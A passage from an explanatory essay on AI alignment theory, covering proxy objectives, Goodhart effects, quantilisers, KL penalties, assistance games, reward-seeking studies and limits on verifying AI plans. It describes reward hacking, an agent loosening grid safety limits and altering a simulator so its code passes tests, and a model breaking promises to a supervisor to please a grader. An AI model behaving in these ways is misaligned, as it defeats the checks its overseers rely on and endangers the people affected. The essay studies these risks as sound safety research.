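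Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which can hold even when true value has a lowest possible score. It requires that the proxy omit some variable that is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that variable at its minimum be worse than the present state. Together with Theorem 1, the condition guarantees that a robot that settles at the proxy's maximum leaves people worse off than when it started. Almost everyone would agree that oxygen meets the condition if its minimum is zero.

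So the argument about survival requires only Theorem 1 and a floor lower than people can survive, not the unlimited losses of Theorem 2. Whether the floor is that low depends on physics and engineering, and it may not be. In Russell's ocean example, the reaction stopped with three-quarters of the oxygen left, which is enough for most of humanity.

### A good that people need to stay alive

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, apply the model directly to human survival. They imagine an economy in which AI has taken over all the important decisions. People need two kinds of consumption, *C*₁ and *C*₂, and the second includes something essential, such as fresh water, oxygen or a survivable air temperature. The system's objective counts only *C*₁. It can use the economy's output *Y* for either kind of consumption or for adding to *K*, the stock of machines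 and computers, which wears out at a rate δ:

change in *K* = *Y* − *C*₁ − *C*₂ − δ*K*

Each unit of *C*₂ uses up output and adds nothing to the system's score, so the system cuts it to the minimum, typically zero. People die out as soon as *C*₂ falls below subsistence level, even if it stays above zero.

Growiec and Prettner add a variant in which the system cannot yet provide *C*₁ without *C*₂. It might depend on human workers, for instance, who need water. The system supplies both until somebody, or the system itself, discovers a way to provide *C*₁ alone. In the model, the probability that humanity survives is 1 before that date and 0 from then on. Decades of safe operation before the discovery would be no evidence about what happened afterwards, because the system would have been supplying the water for its own purposes.

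The equation treats *C*₂ as something the system has to spend resources on. That assumption fits fresh water, which people, farms and data centres all take from the same rivers, better than it fits oxygen. Plants and plankton supply oxygen without anyone's help, so leaving it alone takes no resources, while removing it from the whole atmosphere would take a huge amount. The model applies to oxygen only if the system gains something by using it up, as in Russell's example, where the reaction consumes oxygen. Growiec and Prettner also start from the moment of takeover, so their equation cannot be used to estimate how likely a takeover is.

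### Errors other than omission

Even a complete list of attributes may not be enough, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They study proxies that rise with every attribute people value but weigh the attributes differently from how people do. Their theorem concerns the Pareto frontier, the states in which no attribute can increase unless another decreases, and assumes that attributes can only vary within limits. If people would consider at least one state on the frontier terrible, then some proxy that counts every attribute leads a strong enough optimiser to that state. In one example, an AI agent that runs a restaurant has learned to value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With the wrong weights, it serves as many meals as it can and sacrifices satisfaction entirely.

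Cross and colleagues also describe a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. A proxy can match human preferences exactly on three settings and still score the fourth highest, even though it makes two trains collide. Ten switches would have 1,024 settings, and a proxy that was wrong about only one of them could still score a collision highest. But Cross and colleagues prove only that such proxies exist, not how often training would produce one, and they concede that one of the proxies they construct for a similar proof isn't particularly natural.

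A proxy can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a small reward for a useful means can stop a system from pursuing the end. Suppose a climate system gets 100 points for each large carbon store it fills and 5 points for each day it has plenty of energy in reserve. Filling a store exhausts the reserve, which then takes 1,000 days to rebuild. Filling stores therefore earns about a tenth of a point per day, while keeping the reserve earns 5. The system would hoard energy and never store any carbon. It would be useless, but if larger reserves earned more points, it would also compete with people for energy.

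### Testing the assumptions

Sienicki and Sienicki caution that these mechanisms do not make every proxy harmful and that stronger optimisation does not always lower true value. Whether the theorems apply to a real AI system depends largely on three assumptions.

Theorem 1 assumes a fixed objective, but developers currently change theirs often. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), they train general-purpose models in several stages with different objectives, keeping the model close to the previous version at each stage. The assumption is more realistic for a plan that finishes before anyone thinks of revising it, or for a system that people can no longer correct. Growiec and Prettner assume that people can no longer correct the system.

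Full optimisation is a stronger assumption. The robot in the model keeps going until the proxy is as high as it can be, and Theorem 1 doesn't specify how long that takes. In the four-attribute example, a robot that stopped anywhere on the way from 16 to 20 would only have done good. Neth accepts that the theorem is about the long run, but points to 2023 experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues in which true performance followed a similar curve during AI training, so real systems can evidently optimise too far well before they reach a theoretical maximum.

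Some designs avoid full optimisation on purpose. Cross and colleagues recommend the quantiliser, a system that picks at random from, say, the best tenth of its possible actions. If one plan in a thousand could kill everyone and also scores highest, a pure optimiser will always choose it. A quantiliser that picks from the best hundred will choose it one time in a hundred, which is still far too often. The method also offers little protection if most high-scoring plans are harmful.

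The third assumption, that everything competes for one budget, is the most doubtful. The proof works only if lowering an omitted attribute frees resources for a listed one. Many conditions for human survival instead support attributes that an objective might list. Insects pollinate crops, so a system with harvests in its objective would score lower if it wiped out the insects, even if its designers had never thought of them. More generally, a system has a reason to protect whatever its listed attributes depend on.

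Machines don't depend on the same things as people. They don't need breathable air, and oxygen corrodes metal. As long as an AI system relies on human workers, it has an indirect reason to keep the air breathable. The kind of technology that Growiec and Prettner describe would remove that reason.

### What the remedies require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies and then combine them. In the first, the robot keeps every omitted variable at its present level. Any rise in a suitably chosen proxy then raises true value by the same amount, because nothing else has changed. If the four attributes start at 1, 1, 5 and 5, the robot can use the spare budget to raise the first two to 5, which increases the total from 12 to 20. If they start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, there is no spare budget, so the robot can do nothing useful even though a better state exists.

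The larger difficulty is that the robot has to keep many things unchanged, and nobody has specified what they all are. Impact penalties are meant to avoid this problem by discouraging changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that doing so reliably will remain hard.

In the second remedy, people inspect the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the robot a new proxy or switch it off. This fails if the robot is wasteful, because it might lower an omitted variable enormously for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first inspection. The best result people can guarantee is then zero, which they get by switching the robot off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which lowers an omitted variable only as much as it needs to.

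They then define the sensitivity of an attribute as the true value it adds per unit of budget. In the four-attribute example this is 1/(2*s*ᵢ). Revenue and engagement start at 1, while diversity and well-being start at 7, so an extra unit of budget at the start adds about seven times as much value if it goes to either of the first two. If the proxy lists the most sensitive attributes, any small efficient step that raises the proxy also raises true value. People have to update the list before the robot has moved far, so the robot must not change the world faster than they can react.

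*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports simulations of a related method, which uses human preferences to correct a hand-written proxy. In a small grid world, the method eventually achieved near-optimal behaviour even when the original proxy was too pessimistic, though it needed more preferences in that case. Unlike an ocean, a grid world can be reset after a bad result.

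Regular updates can also get stuck short of the best state. Suppose the proxy can list two attributes and the four attributes have values of 3, 3, 3 and 8.54, a total of 17.5. Three attributes tie for most sensitive, so the guarantee doesn't hold for any choice of two. The combined remedy avoids this problem by listing the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and holding the others steady. The robot evens out the 8.54 and one of the 3s at about 6.4 each, which raises the total to 18.8, and further rounds bring it towards 20. This method provably converges on the best state, but it has the requirements of both separate remedies.

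Neth points out that it also requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on true value. Designers use proxies because they can't do that. Neth's more modest suggestion is to choose the best proxy available, watch whether things are getting better or worse overall, and stop when they get worse. This needs much less information, but it assumes that the system lets people switch it off and that they notice the harm in time. The effects of optimisation may be delayed, and other causes may hide them. If fish stocks fell ten years after an AI system began to alter the sea, its operators would have to work out whether the cause was the system, overfishing or a warmer climate, and the system would still be running while they did so.

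## How much a designer would have to specify

A designer worried about omissions could try to put more into the objective. Marklund and colleagues work out how much the objective would have to contain before a very capable system could optimise it safely. They measure this in bits, counting only bits about what people want. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

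### Agents that know nothing about people

In this model, the true objective *r\** gives every outcome a value from −1 to 1. The designer writes the proxy objective *r̂* before the agent knows its environment, and cannot change it afterwards. The agent then learns how the environment responds to anything it might do, and adopts the policy (a complete way of acting) with the highest expected proxy score. For the coding agent that runs a utility's power grid, an outcome is everything it goes on to observe, including requests, incoming data and test logs.

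Marklund and colleagues compare two agents that have no information about people's wishes. One of them also knows nothing about the world. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and stays there, useless but harmless. *V*₀ is the best expected true value that such an uninformed policy can reach. For the utility, *V*₀ is the value of the grid under its present human managers.

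The other agent understands the world very well but optimises an objective unrelated to anything people want, such as the score an untrained network gives to camera images. A superintelligent robot with this objective would rearrange the world to produce the highest-scoring images, and the result might look nothing like the world people live in. Marklund and colleagues assume that the true value of such results averages close to zero, far below *V*₀. The uninformed value, *u*, is this average plus half a standard deviation, which their proof adds to allow for variation in the true values.

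The safety threshold *V*† lies between *u* and *V*₀, and any expected value below it counts as catastrophic. The grid agent could push the expected value below *V*† through a series of small changes to the software. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits to reduce outages. It then alters the simulator so that its code keeps passing the tests. The proxy score rises while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. A designer who noticed this trick could rule it out, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

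### Theorem 1

The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows its environment could bring the outcome about, averaged over all the environments the agent might turn out to be in. Let *p* be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Theorem 1 gives a minimum for the information about *r\** that *r̂* must contain if expected true value is to stay at or above the threshold:

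information ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*(*V*† ‖ *u*)

where *D*(*a* ‖ *b*) = *a* log₂(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) log₂((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it compares a coin that lands heads with probability *a* to one that lands heads with probability *b*. *D* is roughly the information needed to find a safe outcome when most outcomes are unsafe.

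The factor 1/*p* arises because a safe outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it. For example, a designer might describe a grid that runs safely on a new power station, but the station might never open. The designer therefore needs a list of safe outcomes long enough to include one the agent can reach. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being reachable, the agent will go through about a million before it finds one.

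Marklund and colleagues first prove the result for a simple case, in which all outcomes are sorted at random into 1/*p* groups, only one of which is attainable. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. Since the designer doesn't know which group it will be, a good outcome has to have the highest score in every group. The designer can't use information about one group to learn about another, so they have to specify the amount of information *D* separately for each group.

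### How large the bound is

With a threshold of 0.5 and an uninformed value of 0.01, *D* is 0.5 log₂(50) + 0.5 log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the bound is about 2.33 million bits. That is less than 300 kilobytes, about half the text of a novel. If the designer supplied the information by choosing between pairs of outcomes, they would need to make at least 2.3 million choices, because each choice gives at most one bit. Meta collected about 1.4 million choices of this kind for its Llama 2 language models in 2023.

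| Attainability | Uninformed value | *D* (bits) | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.01 | 2.33 | 0.29 megabytes |
| One in a million | 0.000001 | 8.97 | 1.1 megabytes |
| One in a billion | 0.01 | 2.33 | 0.29 gigabytes |
| One in a trillion | 0.01 | 2.33 | 0.29 terabytes |

If the uninformed value is ten thousand times smaller, the bound grows by a factor of less than four. Attainability matters much more, because the bound is inversely proportional to *p*.

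Marklund and colleagues give far larger estimates. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. The total would be millions or billions of terabytes, which nobody could supply. But for *D* alone to reach one terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, the uninformed value would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. A value that small could make sense if an outcome is a raw record of observations, because almost every possible record is meaningless noise. The agent would then need the designer's help to tell noise from a working grid.

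These are also minimums. The theorem shows that an objective with less information fails, and leaves open whether one with more would succeed.

### What makes the number astronomical

Theorem 1 assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learned how much people dislike a blackout on Monday would learn nothing about how much they would dislike one on Tuesday. Real preferences are not independent in this way, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation.

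Their Theorem 2 allows some generalisation. It assumes that outcomes are grouped into cells and that the agent knows all outcomes in a cell have the same true value, but can't generalise from one cell to another. The bound has the same form, but *p* is now the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in the most attainable cell. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may hardly help, because if similar outcomes are all attainable or all unattainable together, a cell is no easier to reach than any single outcome in it.

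The bound depends heavily on that "if". If a cell contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63 per cent, and the bound falls from 2.33 million bits to 3.7. Much of what distinguishes one outcome from another on a power grid is harmless in this way. Many agents could get through a year without a blackout, even though none could reproduce a particular year's sensor readings to the last digit. But if the new power station never opens, every outcome that depends on it becomes unattainable at once. The true figure is probably between these extremes, and nobody has estimated it.

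The agent also has to know where one cell ends and another begins, which is itself information about preferences. The logs may look the same whether a year had few outages because the equipment was sound or because the agent loosened the limits.

The bound depends just as much on the assumption that the designer writes the objective in advance. In the simple case with a million groups, a designer who already knew which group was attainable would need to describe only that one, and the bound would be 2.33 bits.

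Language models are a less clear case, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone gives them an objective. Marklund and colleagues say that their results cover any objective that current industrial methods produce, including one learned from human ratings or from a written constitution. But the theorem allows the information to come from any source, so human writing might supply enough. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), roughly 60 terabytes of text. If one bit in a thousand were about what people want, that would be 60 gigabytes, easily enough for an attainability of one in a billion but too little for one in a trillion. The model's storage is also limited. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds two terabytes, so if the requirement were millions of terabytes, no present model could contain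 a safe objective.

However, the theorem counts only information in the objective. A model may have learned from its training text that people need oxygen even though its objective doesn't include oxygen. Russell made this point in reply to Brooks. Designers can try to bring that knowledge into the objective by rewarding whatever the model predicts people would approve of. The objective then draws on everything the model has learned, but a strong search will also find plans it wrongly predicts people would approve of.

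### A crude objective and a limited search

Theorem 3 is more encouraging. Marklund and colleagues call it Goldilocks' Law because it concerns an agent whose capability is limited by just the right amount. The agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies. A number λ, the optimisation pressure, controls how far it moves towards policies with higher proxy scores. When λ is zero, the agent ignores the proxy, and when λ is very high, it almost always takes the top-scoring policy. However few bits the designer can supply, some proxy within that limit, combined with some positive λ, gives an expected true value higher than *V*₀. The only condition is that the starting policies may turn out to differ in quality.

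The proof uses a proxy made of a small fraction of the true objective plus a lot of random noise. Under light optimization pressure, the noise averages out, leaving a slight preference for better policies.

An invented example shows how the benefit can disappear. An agent has 1,000 possible policies for a grid. Of these, 500 are good, with a true value and proxy score both equal to 0.7, and 499 are mediocre, with both equal to 0.3. The last policy loosens the safety limits, which gives it a proxy score of 1 and a true value of −1. The agent picks each policy with probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of λ times its proxy score, as in the theorem.

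| Pressure λ | Average true value | Chance of loosening the limits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 3.8% |
| 20 | −0.06 | 45% |
| 30 | −0.90 | 94% |

The average is best at a pressure of 5, but at that pressure the agent is almost eight times as likely to loosen the limits as it was at the start. That may be a reasonable trade if the worst case is a blackout, but it would be much harder to defend if the worst case were extinction. Theorem 3 also proves only that a suitable λ exists, which doesn't help a designer find it.

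### Quantilisers

Cross and colleagues recommend the quantiliser, which limits optimisation in a way that guarantees a bound on expected harm. Jessica Taylor proposed it while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. The designer starts with a base distribution over actions, for instance one based on how likely a person would be to take each action. The quantiliser ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q*, and picks from that fraction at random, using the base weights. Discarding the rest makes each remaining action at most 1/*q* times as likely as before. The expected harm of any kind that the objective leaves out is therefore at most 1/*q* times what it would be under the base distribution.

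If a utility's engineers cause a major blackout once in every 100,000 software changes, a quantiliser that picks from the best tenth of their changes will cause one at most once in 10,000, and one that picks from the best hundredth at most once in 1,000. Nobody has to know how the blackouts happen or mention them in the objective. This avoids the problem of the long list, because people's ordinary behaviour avoids many dangers that nobody would think to write down. In MIRI's example, a system asked to cure cancer could lower cancer rates by giving people another fatal disease. Human researchers would hardly ever do that, so a quantiliser based on their behaviour would be unlikely to do it either.

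Taylor also proved that no other method offers a better guarantee when only the average hidden cost of ordinary behaviour is known. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed that this guarantee depends on the hidden effects being costs. If some actions also have large hidden benefits, ordinary behaviour may look safe on average only because those benefits offset terrible harms. A quantiliser could then keep the harmful actions and discard the beneficial ones. When hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only plain imitation keeps a guarantee.

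Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty proxies. In one, a car was supposed to reach a finish line but scored for being as far to the right as possible. In another, a one-legged robot was supposed to move forwards but scored for leaning forwards. The third was a pinball game in which a player could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Systems that simply optimised the proxy parked the car on a hill, made the robot fall over and trapped the ball. The quantilisers did better than these systems on all three tasks. However, they clearly outperformed plain imitation of human players only on the robot task, when picking from the best hundredth, and did somewhat worse than imitation on the car and pinball tasks. Taylor's guarantee applied only to the pinball task.

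Taylor recognised that repeated choices can defeat the method. A harm might require ten particular steps in a row, each of which engineers take one time in ten. They would complete the sequence by chance once in ten billion attempts. But if each of those steps scores in the top tenth, a quantiliser that picks from the best tenth at every step will complete the sequence every time. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this, but the designer then needs a base distribution over whole plans.

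*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted distribution would come from. The utility has years of records of software changes, but there are no records of removing 1.2 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, because nobody has done it. If one in a million of the plans people might propose would work, a quantiliser would have to pick from roughly the best millionth to have a good chance of choosing one that works. The bound on expected harm would then be a million times the expected harm of an ordinary plan. A superintelligent system is attractive because it might do what people can't, but quantilisers suit tasks that people already sometimes do well.

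Shah and colleagues reject this family of methods as a safeguard because they expect weaker optimisation to reduce performance on everything. They are more hopeful about limiting how far ahead a system plans. During training, the system gets credit for steps that a person approves, instead of for results beyond a short horizon. In experiments by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, this prevented some tricks that take several steps, including writing easy software tests and then code to pass them. But an AI system working on the atmosphere needs credit for results decades away, so the people approving each step would have to foresee those results themselves.

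### Staying close to a trusted model

Developers of language models already use a softer limit. While training a model to score well, they penalise it for diverging from an earlier version, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The example with 1,000 policies uses the same kind of penalty. The penalty limits average behaviour but, unlike a quantiliser, does not cap how much more likely a single action can become. Turning a one-in-a-million action into a certainty adds only about 20 bits of divergence, which a large enough reward would outweigh.

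How well this works depends on how wrong the proxy can be in rare cases. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes errors with light tails from errors with heavy tails. Human height has light tails, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, and wealth has heavy ones. If the proxy's errors have light tails, loosening the penalty can bring very large real gains. If they have heavy tails, some policies earn an arbitrarily high score but are no better for people than the earlier model. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails, but those models rated text. Heavy tails are common in real-world measurements, so a score based on tonnes of carbon might have heavy-tailed errors.

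*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that results fall further below the ideal as the proxy's errors grow and the penalty weakens. Averaging several reward models can help, but not with mistakes they all share. If none of the people who supplied the ratings thought about oxygen, every model trained on those ratings could have the same gap.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes a more basic weakness. The penalty is meant to convey the instruction in the title, but the earlier version is usually only a prediction of what a trusted person would do. A predictor that allows for its own mistakes gives some probability to things the person would never do, and a strong optimiser can search among those for high scores. Cohen and colleagues prove that the penalty then stops being reliable for an advanced agent. They judged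 systems at the time too weak to show the full effect, though an experiment with a language model suggested that it could matter in practice. They propose a stricter rule, "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

### Learning what people want along the way

All these methods accept a fixed objective and weaken the search for ways to achieve it. Russell proposes changing the objective instead, by building a system that starts out uncertain what people want and keeps learning. The usual formal model is an assistance game, in which a person and a machine share an objective that only the person knows. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Russell's principles make human behaviour the machine's ultimate source of information about that objective.

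If an agent keeps learning while it works, its objective doesn't have to be complete before it starts. The utility's engineers would only have to answer when the agent asked whether it could loosen the safety limits, rather than rank a million hypothetical grids. Marklund and colleagues suggest this kind of online learning as a possible remedy. The designer can give feedback while watching the agent, and the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn about people's wishes from its surroundings. They leave open whether this would be enough to avert catastrophe.

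Current training doesn't do much to encourage such questions. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), developers reward language models for single replies that people rate highly, which discourages the models from asking for clarification or expressing doubt about what the user wants. *AssistanceZero* trained an assistant in a Minecraft assistance game, where it had to work out what a person was trying to build. The assistant also needed a model of how people respond to its actions. Mistakes in that model waste some blocks in Minecraft, but a system that misjudged how people would respond to a change in the sea could do lasting damage.

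People's preferences also change, as Russell acknowledges. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives learning methods that work even if a person's preferences change every round, provided the sequence of changes is fixed before the game begins. It also proves fundamental limits on learning in an adaptive setting, where the sequence is not fixed beforehand. Those limits apply to an assistant that influences what people want.

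*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that an assistance game still optimises a fixed model of human preferences. The machine is uncertain which utility function a person has but assumes that the person has one. If people's values don't fit that form, more observation won't correct the mistake. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) adds that the amount of communication even ideal agents need to reach reliable agreement can grow exponentially with the size of the task space. Asking questions as the work proceeds can save a lot of effort when few questions matter, but it doesn't make every task manageable.

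The machine also has to identify what to ask people about. In Russell's ocean example, a system that had never considered the reaction with oxygen would not ask about it. Feedback after the plan was carried out would come too late, and feedback beforehand helps only if people can judge a plan by inspecting it.

### Whether trained models optimise outcomes at all

Theorem 1 describes an agent that picks the best policy for an explicit objective. Developers instead train most deployed language models against an objective for a limited time and then freeze their parameters, so a deployed model doesn't have to calculate expected proxy scores. Some researchers worry that such models still behave as if they were optimising an outcome. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether frozen systems are safe.

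Some evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, in which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained copies of each version on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing tasks and OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership preferred finishing tasks. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when they said it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Over training, the model had become much more sensitive to what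 it believed the grader rewarded.

The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. Differences in training might explain this. *Physics of RL* finds, in a mathematical toy model, that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help settle the question.

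A model that seeks a grader's approval also has a much narrower goal than one that pursues a state of the world. Højmark and colleagues point out that when no grader is present, the approval it seeks is undefined. Such a model has no obvious reason to change an ocean unless it expects a grader to reward the change. The same researchers found that reward-seeking can depend on context, so a model may reason about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

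Behaviour alone may not reveal a model's goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives the example of a mouse that cannot reach any cheese. Its random wandering is as consistent with wanting cheese as with any other goal. Similarly, a model that cannot alter the atmosphere behaves the same whether or not it would alter it if it could.

A plan for the whole atmosphere would also require a system to keep the same aim for years. According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026), larger models have more consistent preferences, and reasoning before answering increases that consistency, but models' personas drift over long conversations and long agentic tasks. For now, this drift would probably disrupt a harmful plan that took decades, but developers have a good reason to eliminate it because it would disrupt useful plans too.

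## Whether a plan can be checked before it is carried out

If an AI system only proposes plans, people can reject the harmful ones. How much protection this gives depends on what reviewers can find out about a plan before they approve it.

### What a reviewer would need to know

Suppose a government receives an AI-written plan to make the oceans absorb ten billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by adding alkaline minerals. Officials can commission research on every harm they can name, such as damage to shellfish, but not on a harm nobody has thought of. Russell's catalyst, for example, would pass a review limited to the sea, because it damages the air.

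A plan can cause harm through interactions between the natural systems it affects. If it affects 20 systems, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, far more than anyone could study separately. Harms can also be delayed. Water that sinks in the North Atlantic can take about a thousand years to return to the surface, so some effects could appear long after everyone who approved the plan had died.

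Reviewers may not be able to follow the plan's reasoning either, and, as Wiener warned, a fast machine leaves them little time to catch up. It can sometimes be reasonable to accept a method nobody fully understands if people have long experience with it. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, for example, although scientists still don't fully understand how the drugs work. Reviewers have no such experience to rely on when they judge a plan for a whole ocean.

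### A law that may be too complex to test

Plans would be easier to check with a general theory of which goals lead to disaster. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask what it would take to test such a theory. They define "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" as the hypothesis that virtually any goal specification, pursued to the extreme, will result in human extinction. The hypothesis concerns unlimited optimisation, so it could be true even if no real system ever optimised hard enough to kill anyone.

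The argument they examine for the law has four premises:

1. People cannot specify their values perfectly, because concepts such as "being alive" are hard to define in terms of physics.
2. An imperfect goal gives a system reasons to disrupt its surroundings, because it could use almost anything as a resource.
3. Enough disruption would kill everyone, because people depend on their environment.
4. Restrictions on what a sufficiently powerful system may do will, by default, fail.

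Nobody should test the law by experiment, since a positive result would mean human extinction, so only theoretical models remain. Kovarik and colleagues compare the problem to an argument about whether a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot settle that argument, however precise it is. Likewise, a model used to test an argument about extinction has to include whatever each of the argument's premises is about.

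| What the model must do | An example that fails |
|---|---|
| Build the things people care about out of simpler parts | A game with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| Let the system alter or dismantle almost anything | A virtual conference venue full of inert objects |
| Include outcomes that represent human extinction | A racing game in which the worst outcome is a crashed boat |
| Allow restrictions on the system to fail | A model of the Earth built inside the game Minecraft |
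| Aim to be reasonably accurate | Chess, used as a model of medieval war |

To prove anything, experts must also be able to work out the best strategy for each goal in the model. They can do this for some versions of poker but not for the real world, which meets all the other conditions. Each of those other conditions makes a model more complicated and therefore harder to solve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, by contrast, could prove theorems about their model because it treats something like community well-being as a single number, but for that reason it fails the first condition.

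Kovarik and colleagues conclude that extinction caused by AI might be "invisible to existing scientific methods", whether or not the danger is real. They take no side on whether the law is true. Their conclusion is tentative because they don't rule out a model that meets every condition and can still be solved. They also suggest splitting the question into smaller parts that simpler models could handle. Officials reviewing the ocean plan only need to know whether that plan is fatal, not whether virtually every goal is.

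### What undecidability proves

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) prove in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no program can correctly determine, for every possible program and input, whether running that program on that input will harm people.

The proof uses the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. For any program *T*, one can write a new program that first runs *T* in isolation and then, if *T* stops, does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when *T* stops, so a perfect harm checker would also solve the halting problem, and therefore cannot exist.

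Rice's theorem (1953) shows that, for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that the theorem cannot settle in general whether people can decide if a machine has traits such as being moral or contained.

Even if the theorem applies, it rules out only a single test for all programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends, which anyone can see by reading it. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has been proved. Engineers have also proved that an entire operating system meets its specification.

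Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply, saying that such proofs work only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, and that a machine for tackling epidemics or climate change could not be restricted in this way. CSER answers that designers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, because the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. CSER has the stronger case, particularly for a system that only proposes plans, since reviewers can examine one plan at a time. Alfonseca and colleagues allow that an approximate checker could have an arbitrarily small error rate, though never zero. In an early draft of the paper, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) noted that people run billions of programs without a formal guarantee of safety and are confident, for all practical purposes, that none will start a nuclear war. They doubted that the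 same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

The theorem also has little to do with unknown side effects. In the proof, the harmful operation is known, and the only uncertainty is whether the program will reach it. In Russell's catalyst example, a reviewer could be certain that the plan will release the catalyst and still need chemists to discover that the reaction uses up oxygen.

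Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, recommend building AI systems from operations that engineers have already proved to be aligned, and making sure that the systems always stop. Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains that engineers could then, in principle, check every possible input. In practice there are too many to check, since an input of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An option that needs less computation is to run each output through a "judge function" and replace anything it rejects with a safe default. But whoever writes the judge function for the ocean plan has to know which effects are harmful.

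In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people may be able to verify one fixed system at one moment, but proves that no algorithm can tell, for every system, whether its safety will survive the next change it makes to itself. He concludes that only systems that have stopped changing their behaviour can keep a safety certificate. The proof relies on Rice's theorem, so it leaves open the possibility of showing that a particular change is safe. It still suggests that officials should be more cautious about approving an agent that will keep revising its list of actions than about approving a fixed list, because they will know much less about what they have approved.

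### Trials, reversible steps and simulation

Drug developers test in stages, and if 3,000 people take a drug and none of them suffers a particular harm, the true rate of that harm is probably below one in 1,000. Patients also report symptoms the researchers never asked about. In an ocean trial, somebody has to decide what to measure. Testing Russell's catalyst in a sealed tank would expose the danger only if someone measured the oxygen in the air above the water.

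Expanding in stages also takes time. If the operators of the ocean plan started at 2,500 tonnes a year, about what such projects have removed in total so far, they would need seven tenfold increases to pass ten billion. Observing for five years before each increase would take 35 years in all. If a harm took ten years to appear, the operators would by then be starting work at a hundred times the scale that caused it. Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether people can recognise a dangerous process while intervention is still effective. Here, that depends on each stage lasting longer than the harm takes to appear.

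Some harms don't appear at all on a small scale. In a trial in a single bay, untreated water from the surrounding sea dilutes whatever the operators add. If they treated the whole ocean, no untreated water would be left to dilute it.

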